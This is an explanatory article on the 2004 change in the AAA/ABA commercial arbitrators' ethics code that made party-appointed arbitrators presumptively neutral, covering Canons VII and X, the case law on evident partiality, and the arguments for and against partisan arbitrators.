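# The 2004 change to presumed neutrality for party-appointed arbitrators in the AAA/ABA Code of Ethics

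## Three-member panels and the purpose of an arbitrators' ethics code

The American Arbitration Association and American Bar Association's *Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* (1977) is a set of professional guidelines for people who decide business disputes in arbitration in the United States. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) administers arbitrations, and the American Bar Association (ABA) is the national association of lawyers. A revision that took effect on March 1, 2004 reversed a presumption about a common type of three-arbitrator panel, in which each side picks one arbitrator. Under the 1977 version, those two arbitrators could favor the side that picked them, unless the parties, their rules or the law required otherwise. Since 2004, the Code has presumed that they are neutral unless the parties, their rules or the law provide otherwise.

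### Arbitration by a panel of three

Arbitration takes the place of a lawsuit. The parties agree, often in a contract they signed before any quarrel arose, to submit their dispute to a tribunal of their own choosing, and courts will enforce the tribunal's decision, which lawyers call an award. Olga Byrne (2003), in *A New Code of Ethics for Commercial Arbitrators*, gave speed, cost, privacy and a less hostile atmosphere as the usual reasons for preferring arbitration to court. (Byrne was a law student at Fordham University, writing while the revision was still a draft, and parts of her account rest on interviews with people who worked on the two versions.)

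Parties to an arbitration can choose the procedure, the place of the hearing, and the arbitrators. Many want someone from their own trade. Judge Richard Posner, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, contrasted such a tribunal with an ordinary court and its "austere impartiality but limited knowledge of subject matter." Section 5 of the Federal Arbitration Act, the main federal statute on arbitration, requires courts to follow whatever method of appointment the parties agreed on.

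Most agreements call for one arbitrator or three. A panel of two would deadlock whenever its members disagreed. In the usual panel of three, known as a tripartite panel, each side appoints one arbitrator on its own, and those two choose the third. Sometimes the parties choose the third member themselves, and if nobody can agree, an outside institution or individual makes the appointment. The third arbitrator is also called the chair, umpire or referee. All three hear the evidence, confer in private and vote. An award requires two votes, so when the party-appointed arbitrators disagree, the third arbitrator's vote decides the outcome.

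The arrangement is old. Byrne found it in George Washington's will, which sent any dispute over his estate to "three impartial and intelligent men", one chosen by each disputant and the third by those two. Other traditions were less strict about impartiality. In one documented case from medieval Iceland, a man seeking compensation for the killing of his son let the suspect's brother arbitrate. According to Byrne, the modern custom of each party appointing its own arbitrator grew out of a worry that a single arbitrator might not fully understand each side's arguments.

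The losing side in an arbitration has very little recourse, whoever sits on the panel. Arbitrators need not give reasons or follow the rules of evidence that bind a trial court, and they may draw on their own knowledge of the trade. Courts generally leave an award alone even if the arbitrators misread the contract or the law; the exception Byrne noted, for "manifest disregard" of the law, is narrow. Most losing parties comply. The parties get to choose their judge, and in return they give up most of their right to appeal, which is the ordinary safeguard against a bad judge. An appeals court can correct a trial judge who leaned toward one side, but the loser in an arbitration depends largely on the arbitrators' character, and that is the main argument for a written code of ethics.

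### Neutral, independent, impartial, predisposed

The Code's presumption depends on the terms "independent" and "impartial", which lawyers use loosely in conversation. An *independent* arbitrator has no ties to a party, such as an engineer who has never worked for either of the two builders before her. She could still be partial if she disliked one of them on sight. An *impartial* arbitrator favors neither party, even if she has ties to them, like a livestock judge who knows every farmer in the county and still gives the ribbon to the best animal. Rules on arbitrators cover ties as well as favor because favor is a state of mind, whereas outsiders can check a tie.

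The 2004 Code defines a neutral arbitrator as one who is both independent and impartial. The engineer is neutral if she also comes to the hearing with an open mind. Writers on international arbitration sometimes use *neutral* to mean instead that the arbitrator's nationality differs from that of either party. The American Bar Association and College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Annotations to the Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* reproduce the 2004 text together with court decisions that cite the Code.

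A *predisposed* arbitrator is inclined in advance to decide for the party that appointed them, but must still act honestly and fairly. Suppose an insurer appoints a retired insurance executive who already shares its reading of the policy. She may argue for that reading with her two colleagues, but she may not mislead them about the evidence. An arbitrator who is allowed to be predisposed is called a *non-neutral* arbitrator.

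A default rule applies when the people concerned have not chosen another. For example, the law divides a dead person's property among the relatives unless that person made a will.

Both versions of the Code let parties decide whether the arbitrators they appoint will be neutral, so a panel could have three neutrals in 1980 and can still have two partisans today. The 2004 revision changed the default that applies when the parties never raise the subject.

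### Evident partiality

A party who thinks an arbitrator was biased can ask a court to vacate the award, or set it aside. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Same; vacation; grounds; rehearing* (2024), gives federal courts four grounds for doing so: the award was obtained by corruption, fraud or undue means; there was "evident partiality or corruption in the arbitrators, or either of them"; the arbitrators committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence; or they exceeded their powers. Congress did not define evident partiality, and the leading attempt to define it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Cas. Co* (1968).

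Commonwealth Coatings, a subcontractor, sued the sureties on the prime contractor's bond for money it said it was owed for a painting job. The painting contract contained an arbitration clause, so the claim went to a three-member panel. Commonwealth appointed one arbitrator, the prime contractor appointed another, and those two selected the third. The third arbitrator ran a large engineering consultancy in Puerto Rico, and the prime contractor was one of his regular customers. The work was sporadic, and he had done none for about a year before the arbitration, but it had earned him about $12,000 over four or five years. Some of his advice concerned the projects in the lawsuit. Neither he nor the prime contractor told Commonwealth about this relationship. Commonwealth lost the arbitration and went to court.

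Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, concluded that the "elementary requirements of impartiality" that litigants take for granted before a judge still apply when they agree to arbitrate, and that the award could not stand. A tribunal, he wrote, must avoid even the appearance of bias, so Commonwealth did not have to prove that the engineer had actually favored his customer. He reasoned that because arbitrators decide both the law and the facts and their awards cannot be appealed, courts should, if anything, guard their impartiality more carefully than that of judges.

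Justice Byron White wrote a concurrence that Robert Holtzman (2009), in *The Role of Arbitrator Ethics*, called "classic." White observed that arbitrators are people of the marketplace with many business connections, and that nobody can expect them to provide a complete business biography. He would require arbitrators to disclose any substantial interest in a firm that has done more than trivial business with a party. The parties can then reject the arbitrator at the outset or accept him knowing about the relationship.

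The two opinions lead to different results in close cases, and lower courts have disagreed over how literally to take Black's phrase about appearances. Byrne quoted a stricter test from a federal appeals court in 1999, under which the challenger must show that a reasonable person "would have to conclude" that the arbitrator was partial. Judges applying it consider the size and kind of the arbitrator's personal interest, how direct and how recent the relationship with the party was, and whether that relationship had anything to do with the arbitration. According to Davidson (2012), an arbitrator with the private provider JAMS, challengers had to show more than an appearance of bias everywhere except in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court had vacated an award in 1994 because an arbitrator's law firm had represented the parent company of one party.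 The arbitrator did not know this because he had searched his firm's records for the party's name but not the parent's.

Elsewhere such challenges are unlikely to succeed. The law firm Proskauer's *Federal Court Upholds Arbitral Award Despite Failures to Disclose Potential Bias* (2023) describes a recent example, a dispute between the Panama Canal Authority and the contractor that expanded the canal. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Southeast, upheld the award even though the arbitrators had failed to disclose some possible sources of bias.

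The engineer in *Commonwealth Coatings* was the third member of the panel, whom everybody expected to be neutral. The decision therefore did not settle what "evident partiality" could mean for an arbitrator whom one side had appointed in the hope of a sympathetic hearing.

### How the 1977 Code came about

When the Supreme Court decided *Commonwealth Coatings*, commercial arbitrators in the United States had no formal code of ethics. By the sponsors' account, few cases of unethical conduct had come up. The push for a code came from a single incident in about 1971, which Byrne reconstructed from the lecture notes of Howard Holtzmann, then chair of the AAA's executive committee. After an arbitration had begun, a prominent lawyer's client discovered that the opposing party had hired the arbitrator's law firm. The firm's work was unrelated to the arbitration and handled by a different partner,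 but the lawyer was still uneasy and asked Holtzmann for a copy of the code of ethics. When Holtzmann replied that there wasn't one, the lawyer urged him to have one written.

The AAA and the ABA each appointed a special committee of five, with Holtzmann as chairman. The committee members began by sending a questionnaire to 39,000 people across the country about their practices, and received more than 12,000 replies. About 7,000 respondents had served as arbitrators within the previous five years, and about 4,000 had acted as counsel in an arbitration. The committee also held two public hearings and sent 51,000 copies of an "exposure draft" for comment to bar associations, arbitral institutions, law schools and others interested in the subject. The AAA and the ABA approved the finished Code in 1977.

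Holtzmann told Byrne that the aim was a code reflecting real practice and what practitioners thought ethical, rather than the pronouncements of theorists. Probably few professional codes have drawn on so many responses, which partly supports his claim. But the respondents were largely arbitrators and lawyers, and the businesses whose money was at stake may have had different views. The account of the drafting also comes mostly from Holtzmann.

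Because the Code was drafted from practice, it presumed that party-appointed arbitrators on three-member panels were non-neutral. Its sponsors, the American Arbitration Association and the American Bar Association, stated in the preamble that they would prefer all arbitrators to meet the same ethical standards. But they recognized a long-established practice, in some types of arbitration, of holding party-appointed arbitrators to different standards, and they covered that practice in a separate part of the Code, Canon VII.

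### The Code's legal force

The Code is guidance for arbitrators and parties in commercial arbitration, including cases that the AAA does not administer and arbitrators who are not lawyers. It does not override the parties' agreement, the arbitration rules they have adopted or the applicable law, and it creates no new ground for a court to review an award. Its sponsors set these limits in 1977 and kept them in 2004.

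The Seventh Circuit applied that last limit in *Merit Insurance Co. v. Leatherby Insurance Co.* (1983), a dispute over reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy to cover their own risks. Fourteen years before the arbitration, the neutral arbitrator had worked at another insurer under the man who was now the claimant's president. He did not mention this before his appointment or when the president appeared as a witness. A district court vacated the award, but the Seventh Circuit reversed, holding that the old relationship was not close enough to cast serious doubt on the arbitrator's impartiality. The court also considered affidavits from the two other arbitrators, who denied any sign of partiality. The American Bar Association and College of Commercial Arbitrators summarize the ruling as holding that the statutory test is evident partiality, which a breach of an ethical duty to disclose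 does not meet by itself. "The arbitration rules and code do not have the force of law," Judge Posner wrote. In 2001 the Eighth Circuit quoted *Merit* when it restored an award that a district court had vacated over a party-appointed arbitrator's alleged departures from the Code.

Judges nevertheless cite the Code. Byrne listed ten decisions between 1979 and 2001 that did so, and she thought the Code carried a great deal of moral weight. Holtzman, a California arbitrator who worked on the revision (not Howard Holtzmann), called arbitrators' ethics codes "wholly aspirational" because they generally carry no sanctions. But he thought public confidence in arbitration depended on adherence to them.

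The Code has most of its effect before there is an award to challenge. Anyone offered an appointment must consider whether to accept it and what to disclose. Holtzman regarded full disclosure as the most critical step in the process. If a party objects to a candidate who has not yet been agreed upon, the candidate is not appointed, and an arbitrator already serving will usually withdraw if a party objects. A party who learns of an arbitrator's ties only after losing must prove evident partiality in court, which is far harder. The Code can work this way only if arbitrators know it. Holtzman conceded that many arbitrators in cases without an administering institution, which are the norm in reinsurance, come straight from the industry with no training in arbitration. He knew of no mechanism for bringing the ethics codes to their attention.

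The Code does not cover labor arbitration between unions and employers, which had its own ethics code by 1951, a generation before commercial arbitration did. Lloyd Garrison and David Cole wrote in their foreword to that code, the American Arbitration Association and National Academy of Arbitrators' *Code of Ethics for Arbitrators*, that its successive drafts had to reconcile "strong and divergent views." A later code now governs labor arbitration. Party-appointed labor arbitrators are mostly partisan, as Byrne noted, and the 2004 presumption of neutrality does not apply to them.

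## What a non-neutral arbitrator may and may not do

Before 2004, Canon VII, the last part of the 1977 Code, set out the duties of partisan arbitrators in commercial cases. The American Arbitration Association and American Bar Association wanted everyone to know from the start whether the party-appointed arbitrators were neutral. They were presumed non-neutral unless the contract, the rules or the law required neutrality, or both parties told the arbitrators that all three were to be neutral. A clause that provided only for each side to choose one arbitrator and those two to choose a third therefore produced two partisans. Canon VII also included a warning that the law might require all three to be neutral in cases held outside the United States.

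### The exemptions in Canon VII

The Code's first six canons applied to every arbitrator, but Canon VII exempted non-neutral arbitrators from some of their requirements. It gave no exemption from Canon IV, which governs the hearing, so a non-neutral arbitrator had to treat both parties evenhandedly there and let each be heard, even if she wanted her side to win. Canon V forbids arbitrators to delegate the decision to anyone else, so she would have broken it by simply voting as her appointing party instructed.

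Canon VII's main exemption allowed a non-neutral arbitrator to be predisposed toward the party that appointed her, both in her general conduct and in her decision. In every other respect she had to act in good faith and with integrity and fairness. For example, she could not delay the case, harass a party or witness, or knowingly tell the other arbitrators anything untrue or misleading.

Canon VII exempted non-neutral arbitrators from the rule on new relationships. That rule required neutral arbitrators to avoid forming business, family or social ties that might make them appear biased, both during the case and for a reasonable time afterwards. Under the exemption, a builder appointed to a panel by one of his customers could sign another contract with that customer between hearings.

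A non-neutral arbitrator had to disclose the relationship to the other side, his fellow arbitrators and the party that appointed him. He could describe it in general terms, without the detail that the Code expected of a neutral arbitrator. If the other side asked him to step down, he could refuse. A neutral arbitrator should normally withdraw if one party accuses him of bias, unless the parties have an agreed procedure for challenges or he concludes after careful thought that the objection has no substance. A neutral arbitrator's disclosure therefore gives the parties a chance to object, while a non-neutral arbitrator's mostly helped the opponent and the third arbitrator judge how much to discount what he said.

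A neutral arbitrator generally may not communicate with one party about the case in the other's absence, which is called ex parte communication. A non-neutral arbitrator could discuss any aspect of the case with her appointing party as long as she first announced that she intended to, and one announcement covered the whole case. If the conversations had begun before her appointment or before the first hearing, she had to say so at that hearing. She never had to reveal what anyone had said, and she could write to her appointing party without copying the other side.

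A non-neutral arbitrator had to follow Canon VI's rule against telling anyone about the panel's deliberations, or revealing its decision before all the parties had been told. Canon VII exempted non-neutral arbitrators from the Code's paragraph on payment, which warned arbitrators against haggling with parties and recommended that everyone receive the fee terms in writing.

### What Canon X kept and what it tightened

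Canon X replaced Canon VII in the American Arbitration Association's *Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* (2004). It applies only when the presumption of neutrality does not, and Canon IX sets out how arbitrators determine which rules they are under. The revisers kept the format of a list of exemptions and, almost word for word, the permission to be predisposed. Most of their changes concern disclosure and private conversations.

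| Subject | Canon VII (1977) | Canon X (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | Allowed, both in general conduct and in deciding | Same |
| Relationships and interests | May form new ties to the appointing party during and after the case | Same; may also accept the appointment without being impartial or independent |
| Detail of disclosure | General nature and scope | As full as a neutral arbitrator's |
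| Withdrawal on challenge | No duty to withdraw if only the other side asks | Same |
| Talks with the appointing party | Any aspect of the case except the deliberations, after announcing the intention; contents stay private | Same, but nothing about a matter once the record closes or the parties submit it for decision |
| Talks with the third arbitrator | No specific rule | No oral discussion of the issues without the other non-neutral arbitrator, unless the arbitrators and parties agree; copies of anything written |
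| Secrecy of deliberations | Full secrecy | Full secrecy, restated in Canon X itself |
| Payment | Exempt from the Code's paragraph on payment | Bound by the canon on compensation, though the fee terms may stay private |

The 2004 Code removed the sentence that let a non-neutral arbitrator disclose less detail than a neutral one. It also widened what every arbitrator must disclose, adding any prior knowledge of the dispute and any relationship with another member of the panel. An arbitrator who is unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it. A non-neutral arbitrator must therefore disclose her ties as fully as the chair, although the other side still cannot require her to withdraw because of them.

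The new limit on private talks applies issue by issue. If the parties submit a document dispute to the panel in March, before the main hearing in June, a non-neutral arbitrator may no longer discuss that dispute with the party that appointed her, but she may still discuss the witnesses it plans to call at the hearing. After the record closes, she may not talk to that party about any issue the panel is considering. Under the 1977 text, she could continue these discussions if she kept the deliberations secret, which would have been hard. For example, if she called the party's lawyer in the last week to ask for a better answer on one clause, the lawyer could guess that the clause was worrying the panel.

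The 1977 Code had no specific rule against a non-neutral arbitrator arguing the case to the third arbitrator without the other party-appointed arbitrator present. It imposed only a general duty to let fellow arbitrators participate fully in the proceedings. Canon X of the 2004 Code requires the other party-appointed arbitrator to be present for such a conversation.

The 2004 change to the payment rules is smaller than it looks. A non-neutral arbitrator must now meet the Code's general standard of integrity and fairness when arranging her fee, and she should not ask for a higher fee partway through the case except in extraordinary circumstances. But any party-appointed arbitrator, neutral or not, may still settle the fee privately with the party that appointed her. Neither version of the Code mentions a fee that depends on who wins.

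### Partisan but not dishonest

New York's highest court distinguished partisanship from dishonesty in arbitrators fifteen years before Canon VII. The Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York (HIP), a nonprofit insurer, paid groups of physicians a fixed sum for each patient it insured. It had also promised them a supplement, under criteria to be agreed later. The two sides could not agree, and the dispute went to a tripartite panel. The physicians appointed a lawyer. HIP appointed Dr. George Baehr, who had helped to incorporate it, had been its president from 1950 to 1957, and was still a director and paid consultant. The physicians asked the courts to remove him before the panel could make an award, and won in the trial court and, over dissent, in the first appeal.

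The Court of Appeals reversed by four votes to three and let Baehr sit. Writing for the majority in *Mtr. of Astoria Med. Group (Health Ins.)*, Judge Fuld (1962) reasoned that parties who adopt a familiar kind of panel also adopt its customs. By custom, nobody expected the two party-appointed arbitrators to be neutral. He thought the right to appoint an arbitrator would be worth little if it covered only neutrals. The court enforced the arrangement because the parties had chosen it, and Fuld did not call it ideal or even desirable.

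Fuld wrote that an arbitrator in Baehr's position may be partisan "but not dishonest." Baehr still had to take the statutory oath to hear the dispute faithfully and fairly and to make a just award according to the best of his understanding. If he broke it, the losing side could ask a court to set the award aside for evident partiality or corruption. But it would have to point to overt misconduct, and Baehr's ties to HIP would not be enough.

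Fuld also held that a party could not appoint itself, but that one director among many was not the corporation itself. Chief Judge Desmond, dissenting, found that distinction too weak. Baehr was about to judge the fairness of a decision he had helped to make. Desmond argued that if a company's director could sit on its case, an individual could name himself as arbitrator in his own. On these facts the objection is hard to answer, because a director owes his company loyalty even if he has sworn an arbitrator's oath.

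The New York legislature nevertheless took Fuld's side. Six days after the decision a bill became law that made partiality a ground for vacating an award only when the partial arbitrator had been appointed as a neutral. The courts later followed the same line in a pay dispute between New York City and its police union. There the city named the commissioner of its own labor relations office, according to the decision published by the New York State Courts. As the New York Appellate Digest's *In a Taylor Law Arbitration, Where the Parties Choose the Arbitrators* reports, an appeals court refused to disqualify him, since a party-appointed arbitrator's partiality was not enough without something more. (The Code does not cover labor arbitration, but the New York statute does not share that limit.)

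### Debts and fees

New Jersey was stricter. In 1974 a general contractor, Barcon Associates, hired Tri-County Asphalt as a subcontractor, and their later dispute went to a tripartite panel. Barcon appointed Vincent Spatz, another New Jersey contractor, who had done business with it for about twenty years. When the hearings opened in January 1977, Barcon owed Spatz's firm $26,763.15 for paving work. Barcon paid down the debt in installments during the case, and on one bill Spatz wrote to its president, "Joe Since August!!! Please. Vin." In July, while the panel was deliberating, a Barcon subsidiary paid his firm another $43,005.78 for a separate job. In December the panel voted two to one that Tri-County should pay Barcon $29,500. Barcon still owed Spatz more than $13,000 that day, and he had not told Tri-County about any of these dealings.

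In *Barcon Associates, Inc. v. Tri-County Asphalt Corp* (Pashman, 1981), the Supreme Court of New Jersey threw out the award because Spatz and the party that appointed him had done active and substantial business during the case, which created too great an appearance of partiality. Tri-County had not alleged that Spatz did anything biased on the panel, and the court did not require it to. The court also ordered that in future every arbitrator in the state, whether party-appointed or neutral, must disclose possible conflicts of interest before the proceedings begin. A party that does not object after the disclosure cannot object on those grounds later.

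Pashman quoted and agreed with Canon VII's permission to be predisposed, but his decision goes further than the Code. Canon VII allowed Spatz to keep doing business with Barcon but required him to disclose it, which he did not do. Had he disclosed it, he could have refused Tri-County's request to step down under the Code. In New Jersey, Tri-County could still have gone to court to have him removed, because Pashman objected most to the relationship itself, once the other side had objected to it.

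Dr. Baehr probably could not have sat in New Jersey. Pashman thought it absurd that a party might appoint its own president, and he stressed that the New Jersey statute covered evident partiality in any of the arbitrators. Both courts drew on the same page of a 1925 New York opinion. Fuld relied on its statement that a known interest does not disqualify an arbitrator, while Pashman cited its condemnation of arbitrators who act as champions of the party that named them.

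Justice Clifford's dissent noted, as the majority had not, that Tri-County's own arbitrator worked for a company that had recently done about $3 million of business with Tri-County. Clifford also noted that the contract provided for appointing an arbitrator "to represent" a party that failed to choose one. Both points suggest that the two companies had expected partisan arbitrators, but they do not show that Tri-County expected its opponent's arbitrator to be one of the opponent's creditors.

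A fee can give an arbitrator a more direct interest in the award than a debt can. Thomas Grabbert was hurt in a car accident with an uninsured driver in 1985 and claimed on his own policy with Aetna. Under the policy, the dispute went to a tripartite panel, which unanimously awarded him $43,550, made up of $32,500 plus interest. His arbitrator, Ronald Resmini, then sent a bill for $4,355, ten percent of the award. Resmini said he had made no agreement on the fee beforehand, but usually charged ten percent of any award and nothing if there was none. When Grabbert's lawyer worried about the amount, Resmini cut the bill to $435, and the two agreed to pass off the first figure as a typing error. Resmini admitted that he had discussed such fees with seven or eight people and was probably the only one who thought them proper.

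In *Aetna Cas. & Sur. Co. v. Grabbert* (1991), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island found the fee improper. Justice Shea accepted that party-appointed arbitrators are partisans who should not be held to the standard for judges, so Resmini could favor Grabbert. He also accepted that Canon VII exempted Resmini from the Code's specific rules on payment. But Resmini still had a general duty to protect the integrity of the process, and a share of the award gave him a direct financial interest in the result.

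Shea nevertheless reinstated the award against Aetna because the insurer had not shown that the improper fee affected it. The American Bar Association and College of Commercial Arbitrators trace that conclusion to the unanimous vote, in which even Aetna's own arbitrator agreed to the figure. In *Barcon* the vote was two to one, so a single arbitrator could have decided the case. The two courts also applied different tests. New Jersey required no proof that Spatz's interest had changed anything, whereas Rhode Island required a causal link between the misconduct and the award. Under the Rhode Island test, an arbitrator can clearly violate the Code and leave the losing party with no remedy.

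### Undisclosed conversations

The limits on private talks came up in a Connecticut case between two insurers. Metropolitan Property and Casualty sued J.C. Penney Casualty and its appointed arbitrator, Daniel McNamara, to disqualify McNamara. It alleged that McNamara and J.C. Penney had discussed the substance of the dispute extensively before his appointment, and that he had not disclosed this.

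According to a summary by the American Bar Association and College of Commercial Arbitrators, Judge Nevas (1991) said in *Metropolitan Property & Cas. Ins. v. J.C. Penney Cas. Ins* that McNamara did not have to be neutral but did have to take part fairly, honestly and in good faith, and that his alleged silence about his earlier talks broke the rule on disclosure. These comments on the merits do not bind other courts. The federal court lacked jurisdiction, so Nevas sent the case back to state court without deciding whether to remove McNamara.

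Canon VII supports that reading. It allowed McNamara to talk to J.C. Penney before his appointment without ever revealing the substance, but he had to tell everyone by the first hearing that the talks had taken place. Without that disclosure, Metropolitan could not have known how much its opponent's arbitrator had already heard. The conversations alone would probably not have led a court to vacate an award in J.C. Penney's favor. In a 1993 case between two companies that used the Sunkist name, the losing side complained that the claimant had communicated with its arbitrator both before and after appointing him. The court refused to vacate the award and found his predisposition consistent with the ethical rules.

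### An arbitrator who thinks her side should lose

None of these cases settles what a partisan arbitrator should do when the evidence favors the other side. Suppose a bakery chain claims $400,000 from its oven manufacturer, alleging that faulty thermostats ruined a month's bread. The contract makes the party-appointed arbitrators non-neutral, so Canon VII would have governed them in 1990 and Canon X would govern them today. The bakery appoints Ruth, a retired bakery engineer. During the hearings she reads a maintenance log, already in evidence, and sees that the bakery's staff had rewired the thermostats a week before the first bad batch. She now believes the manufacturer should win. The other two arbitrators have not noticed the entry.

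Both canons let Ruth be predisposed, and neither mentions advocacy. Her freedom to argue for the bakery comes from the practice behind the rule. Byrne described party-appointed arbitrators as making sure their side's position reaches the third arbitrator clearly and effectively. A dissenting judge in the Rhode Island case *McGinity v. Pawtucket Mutual Insurance* went further and wrote that they are expected to advocate and present the facts in the most favorable light. In New Jersey after *Barcon*, Ruth would have to be more careful. Elsewhere she could tell her colleagues that the warranty might cover an oven that the customer has altered, although she finds the argument weak, but she could not tell them that the log contains nothing important.

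It is less clear whether she must point out the log entry. Both canons prohibit untrue or misleading statements to the other arbitrators, but silence is not a statement. If she offers to summarize the log for the others and skips the page about the rewiring, she has misled them and broken the rule. If she keeps quiet while the third arbitrator turns past that page, neither text has a rule that settles the question. Her duty of good faith and fairness suggests that she should speak up, but her permission to favor the bakery suggests that she need not. Her silence would usually do little harm because the manufacturer's own arbitrator and lawyers have every reason to look for the entry, though they could also miss it.

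Suppose Ruth has announced that she will be talking privately to the bakery, and its lawyer mentions a second log that nobody has produced. Under either canon she may keep what was said to herself, but she may not assure her colleagues that they have seen all the records. Both versions of the Code also let an arbitrator ask for more documents when the panel needs them. She could therefore propose that the panel request every maintenance record, without saying why, but neither version requires her to.

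A non-neutral arbitrator appointed by a bakery must not tell it that the panel is leaning against it. In 1990, she could have kept discussing the case with the bakery's lawyer until the award came out, as long as she did not discuss the panel's deliberations. Under Canon X of the 2004 Code, she has to stop once the parties have submitted the case for decision.

When she votes, nothing in either canon prevents her from voting for the manufacturer, and partisan arbitrators do sometimes vote against the party that appointed them, as Aetna's did. It is less clear whether she may vote for the bakery when she is convinced that it should lose. Both texts permit her to be predisposed toward deciding in its favor, but they also require her to decide justly and use independent judgment. Neither specifies how strong the evidence must be before she has to set her predisposition aside.

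The most natural reading is that a predisposition is a leaning the arbitrator starts with. It may tip a close question or make her slower to believe the other side's witnesses. It would no longer excuse a vote for the party that appointed her once she had concluded that the other side should win. Fuld's opinion supports this reading. He wrote that a partisan may not be "blind to the evidence", and an arbitrator who has sworn to make a just award according to the best of her understanding breaks that oath if she votes against her understanding. Pashman likewise counted prejudging a dispute out of partisanship as evident partiality.

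But compliance with both canons on this point depends almost entirely on Ruth's conscience, because no one is likely to catch her if she breaks them. The deliberations are secret, arbitrators need not give reasons, and nobody would be surprised if the bakery's arbitrator voted for the bakery. If the manufacturer lost and went to court in a state that follows Fuld, it would need evidence of something she had openly done.

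A non-neutral arbitrator cannot easily avoid the choice by resigning. Under the 2004 Code, an arbitrator who has accepted an appointment should not withdraw unless unforeseen circumstances make it impossible or impracticable to continue, and Canon X does not exempt her from this rule. The 1977 Code had no such express rule.

If the bakery's arbitrator votes for the manufacturer and the bakery loses, it may ask her to help challenge the award. Under both versions of the Code, she should refuse, although the 1977 text made an exception for help that the law required. In a New York dispute between a landlord and a tenant, the tenant's arbitrator signed a unanimous award and later gave an affidavit against it. In a decision published by the New York State Courts, the judge found that the arbitrator's signature severely undermined the tenant's challenge.

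## Arguments for and against partisan party arbitrators

The disagreement about partisan arbitrators goes back to an older one about what an arbitrator is. In a 1927 article that Byrne summarized, the legal scholar Nathan Isaacs contrasted the "realistic" view that an arbitrator is an agent of the parties, which businesspeople generally held, with the "legalistic" view that an arbitrator is a kind of judge. Only the first view allows an arbitrator to favor the party who hired him.

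Nineteenth-century American courts disagreed about whether arbitrators were the parties' agents. A Tennessee judge wrote in 1844 that an arbitrator "is not an agent" of the party who selected him and must do equal justice to both parties. Chief Justice Gibson of Pennsylvania held that an award's force comes from the power the parties' agreement gives the arbitrators. Isaacs thought English courts were more willing to accept the business view, perhaps because England had a longer history of arbitration.

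Colonial Connecticut had already moved from arbitrators who knew the parties toward arbitrators who resembled judges. According to the historian Bruce Mann, whose work Byrne used, courts in the seventeenth century did not enforce awards. Disputants chose neighbors who knew them and the quarrel, and a loser who ignored the award risked the town's disapproval. That pressure weakened as merchants dealt more with strangers, and in 1753 the colony made disobeying an award punishable as contempt of court. Parties then began to choose justices of the peace, whom they had rarely appointed before. After 1754, at least one served as an arbitrator in forty percent of cases. An arbitrator's closeness to the parties was less useful once awards could be enforced in court and depended less on personal authority.

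### The contract argument

The law professor Alan Scott Rau defended a modern form of the business view in *Integrity in Private Judging* (1997). By Byrne's account, he treated arbitration as a contract first and a form of adjudication second. The argument has four steps:

1. An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement.
2. People who understand what they are agreeing to may give up a protection that exists for their own benefit, and an impartial decider is such a protection.
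3. Businesses that agree to a tripartite panel, in a trade where party-appointed arbitrators take sides, understand that each will face an arbitrator who favors its opponent.
4. They may therefore have partisan arbitrators, and nobody should hold those arbitrators to a judge's standard.

Rau wrote that the only serious question about neutrality concerns the "understanding and underlying assumptions of the contracting parties." Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit similarly wrote in 2002 that the statutory ban on evident partiality has no role if the agreement lets parties select "interested (even beholden)" arbitrators. The case did not require him to go that far, because the arbitrator had represented a subsidiary of the appointing party four years earlier on an unrelated matter, which the court thought would not have disqualified even a federal judge. The Second Circuit, the federal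 appeals court for New York, made a comparable remark in 2018. NYU Law's *Second Circuit's Old-Fashioned Approach to Evident Partiality of Party-Appointed Arbitrator* (2019) criticized that remark as a step backward.

The first two steps are hard to deny when the parties are experienced companies. A company may settle a good claim for half its value or give up its right to a jury, so presumably it may also accept a panel with two partisan arbitrators, particularly when its opponent takes the same risk.

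The third step, a claim of fact, is the weakest part of the argument. Justice Clifford, dissenting in *Barcon*, argued that parties to such clauses are sophisticated enough to know what they are choosing. Pashman replied for the majority that not every party has "a battery of legal advisors." He also doubted that everyone who signs such a clause means to let the other side's advocate talk to the one neutral arbitrator throughout the private deliberations. Both judges relied on their own impressions of commercial practice.

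Consent also means less when only one side knows the arbitrators. Giller (2014), in *Protecting Policyholders from Arbitration Bias*, objected that insurance companies routinely hire arbitrators and give them steady business, while policyholders do not. Giller wrote from the policyholders' side and about private insurance arbitration in general, but the objection fits cases like that of Thomas Grabbert, the injured Rhode Island motorist. He probably did not negotiate the arbitration clause in his car insurance, and Aetna must have known far more than he did about whom to appoint.

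Even if all four steps hold, they show only that parties may choose partisan arbitrators, which both versions of the Code allow. A contract that doesn't mention neutrality still needs a default rule. Rau, like Fuld, answered that the parties adopt the customs of their trade. That works well for two reinsurers who have used partisan panels for years, but badly for a company in its first arbitration, which may never have heard of the practice.

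### The adjudication argument

Opponents of partisan arbitrators begin with what an award does to the side that loses:

1. An award binds both parties, and courts will enforce it.
2. Courts barely review it, so the loser usually cannot get a slanted decision corrected.
3. Anyone who makes a binding, barely reviewable decision about other people's rights owes all of them a judge's impartiality.
4. A party-appointed arbitrator helps to make that decision for both sides, including the side that did not appoint him.
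5. He therefore owes both sides a judge's impartiality.

The arbitration scholar William Park stated the third premise in *Arbitrator Integrity*: "No one with a dog in the fight should judge the competition." The second premise comes from Justice Black's opinion in *Commonwealth Coatings*. Pashman strengthened the first by pointing out that New Jersey's courts can force an unwilling party to arbitrate, enforce the arbitrators' subpoenas and confirm the award. In his view, companies may settle a dispute by any method they like, but they may not ask a court to enforce the result of a process that looks biased. This is a good answer to the first step of the contract argument, because an agreement explains why two companies are before these arbitrators but does not oblige the state to enforce the award.

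Clifford's best reply drew on the majority's waiver rule, arguing that if a partisan arbitrator really taints the process, the opponent's silence after disclosure should not remove the taint. Pashman answered that waiver is an ordinary rule of procedure, that courts can act only when someone asks them to, and that a party could still complain of actual bias that came to light later.

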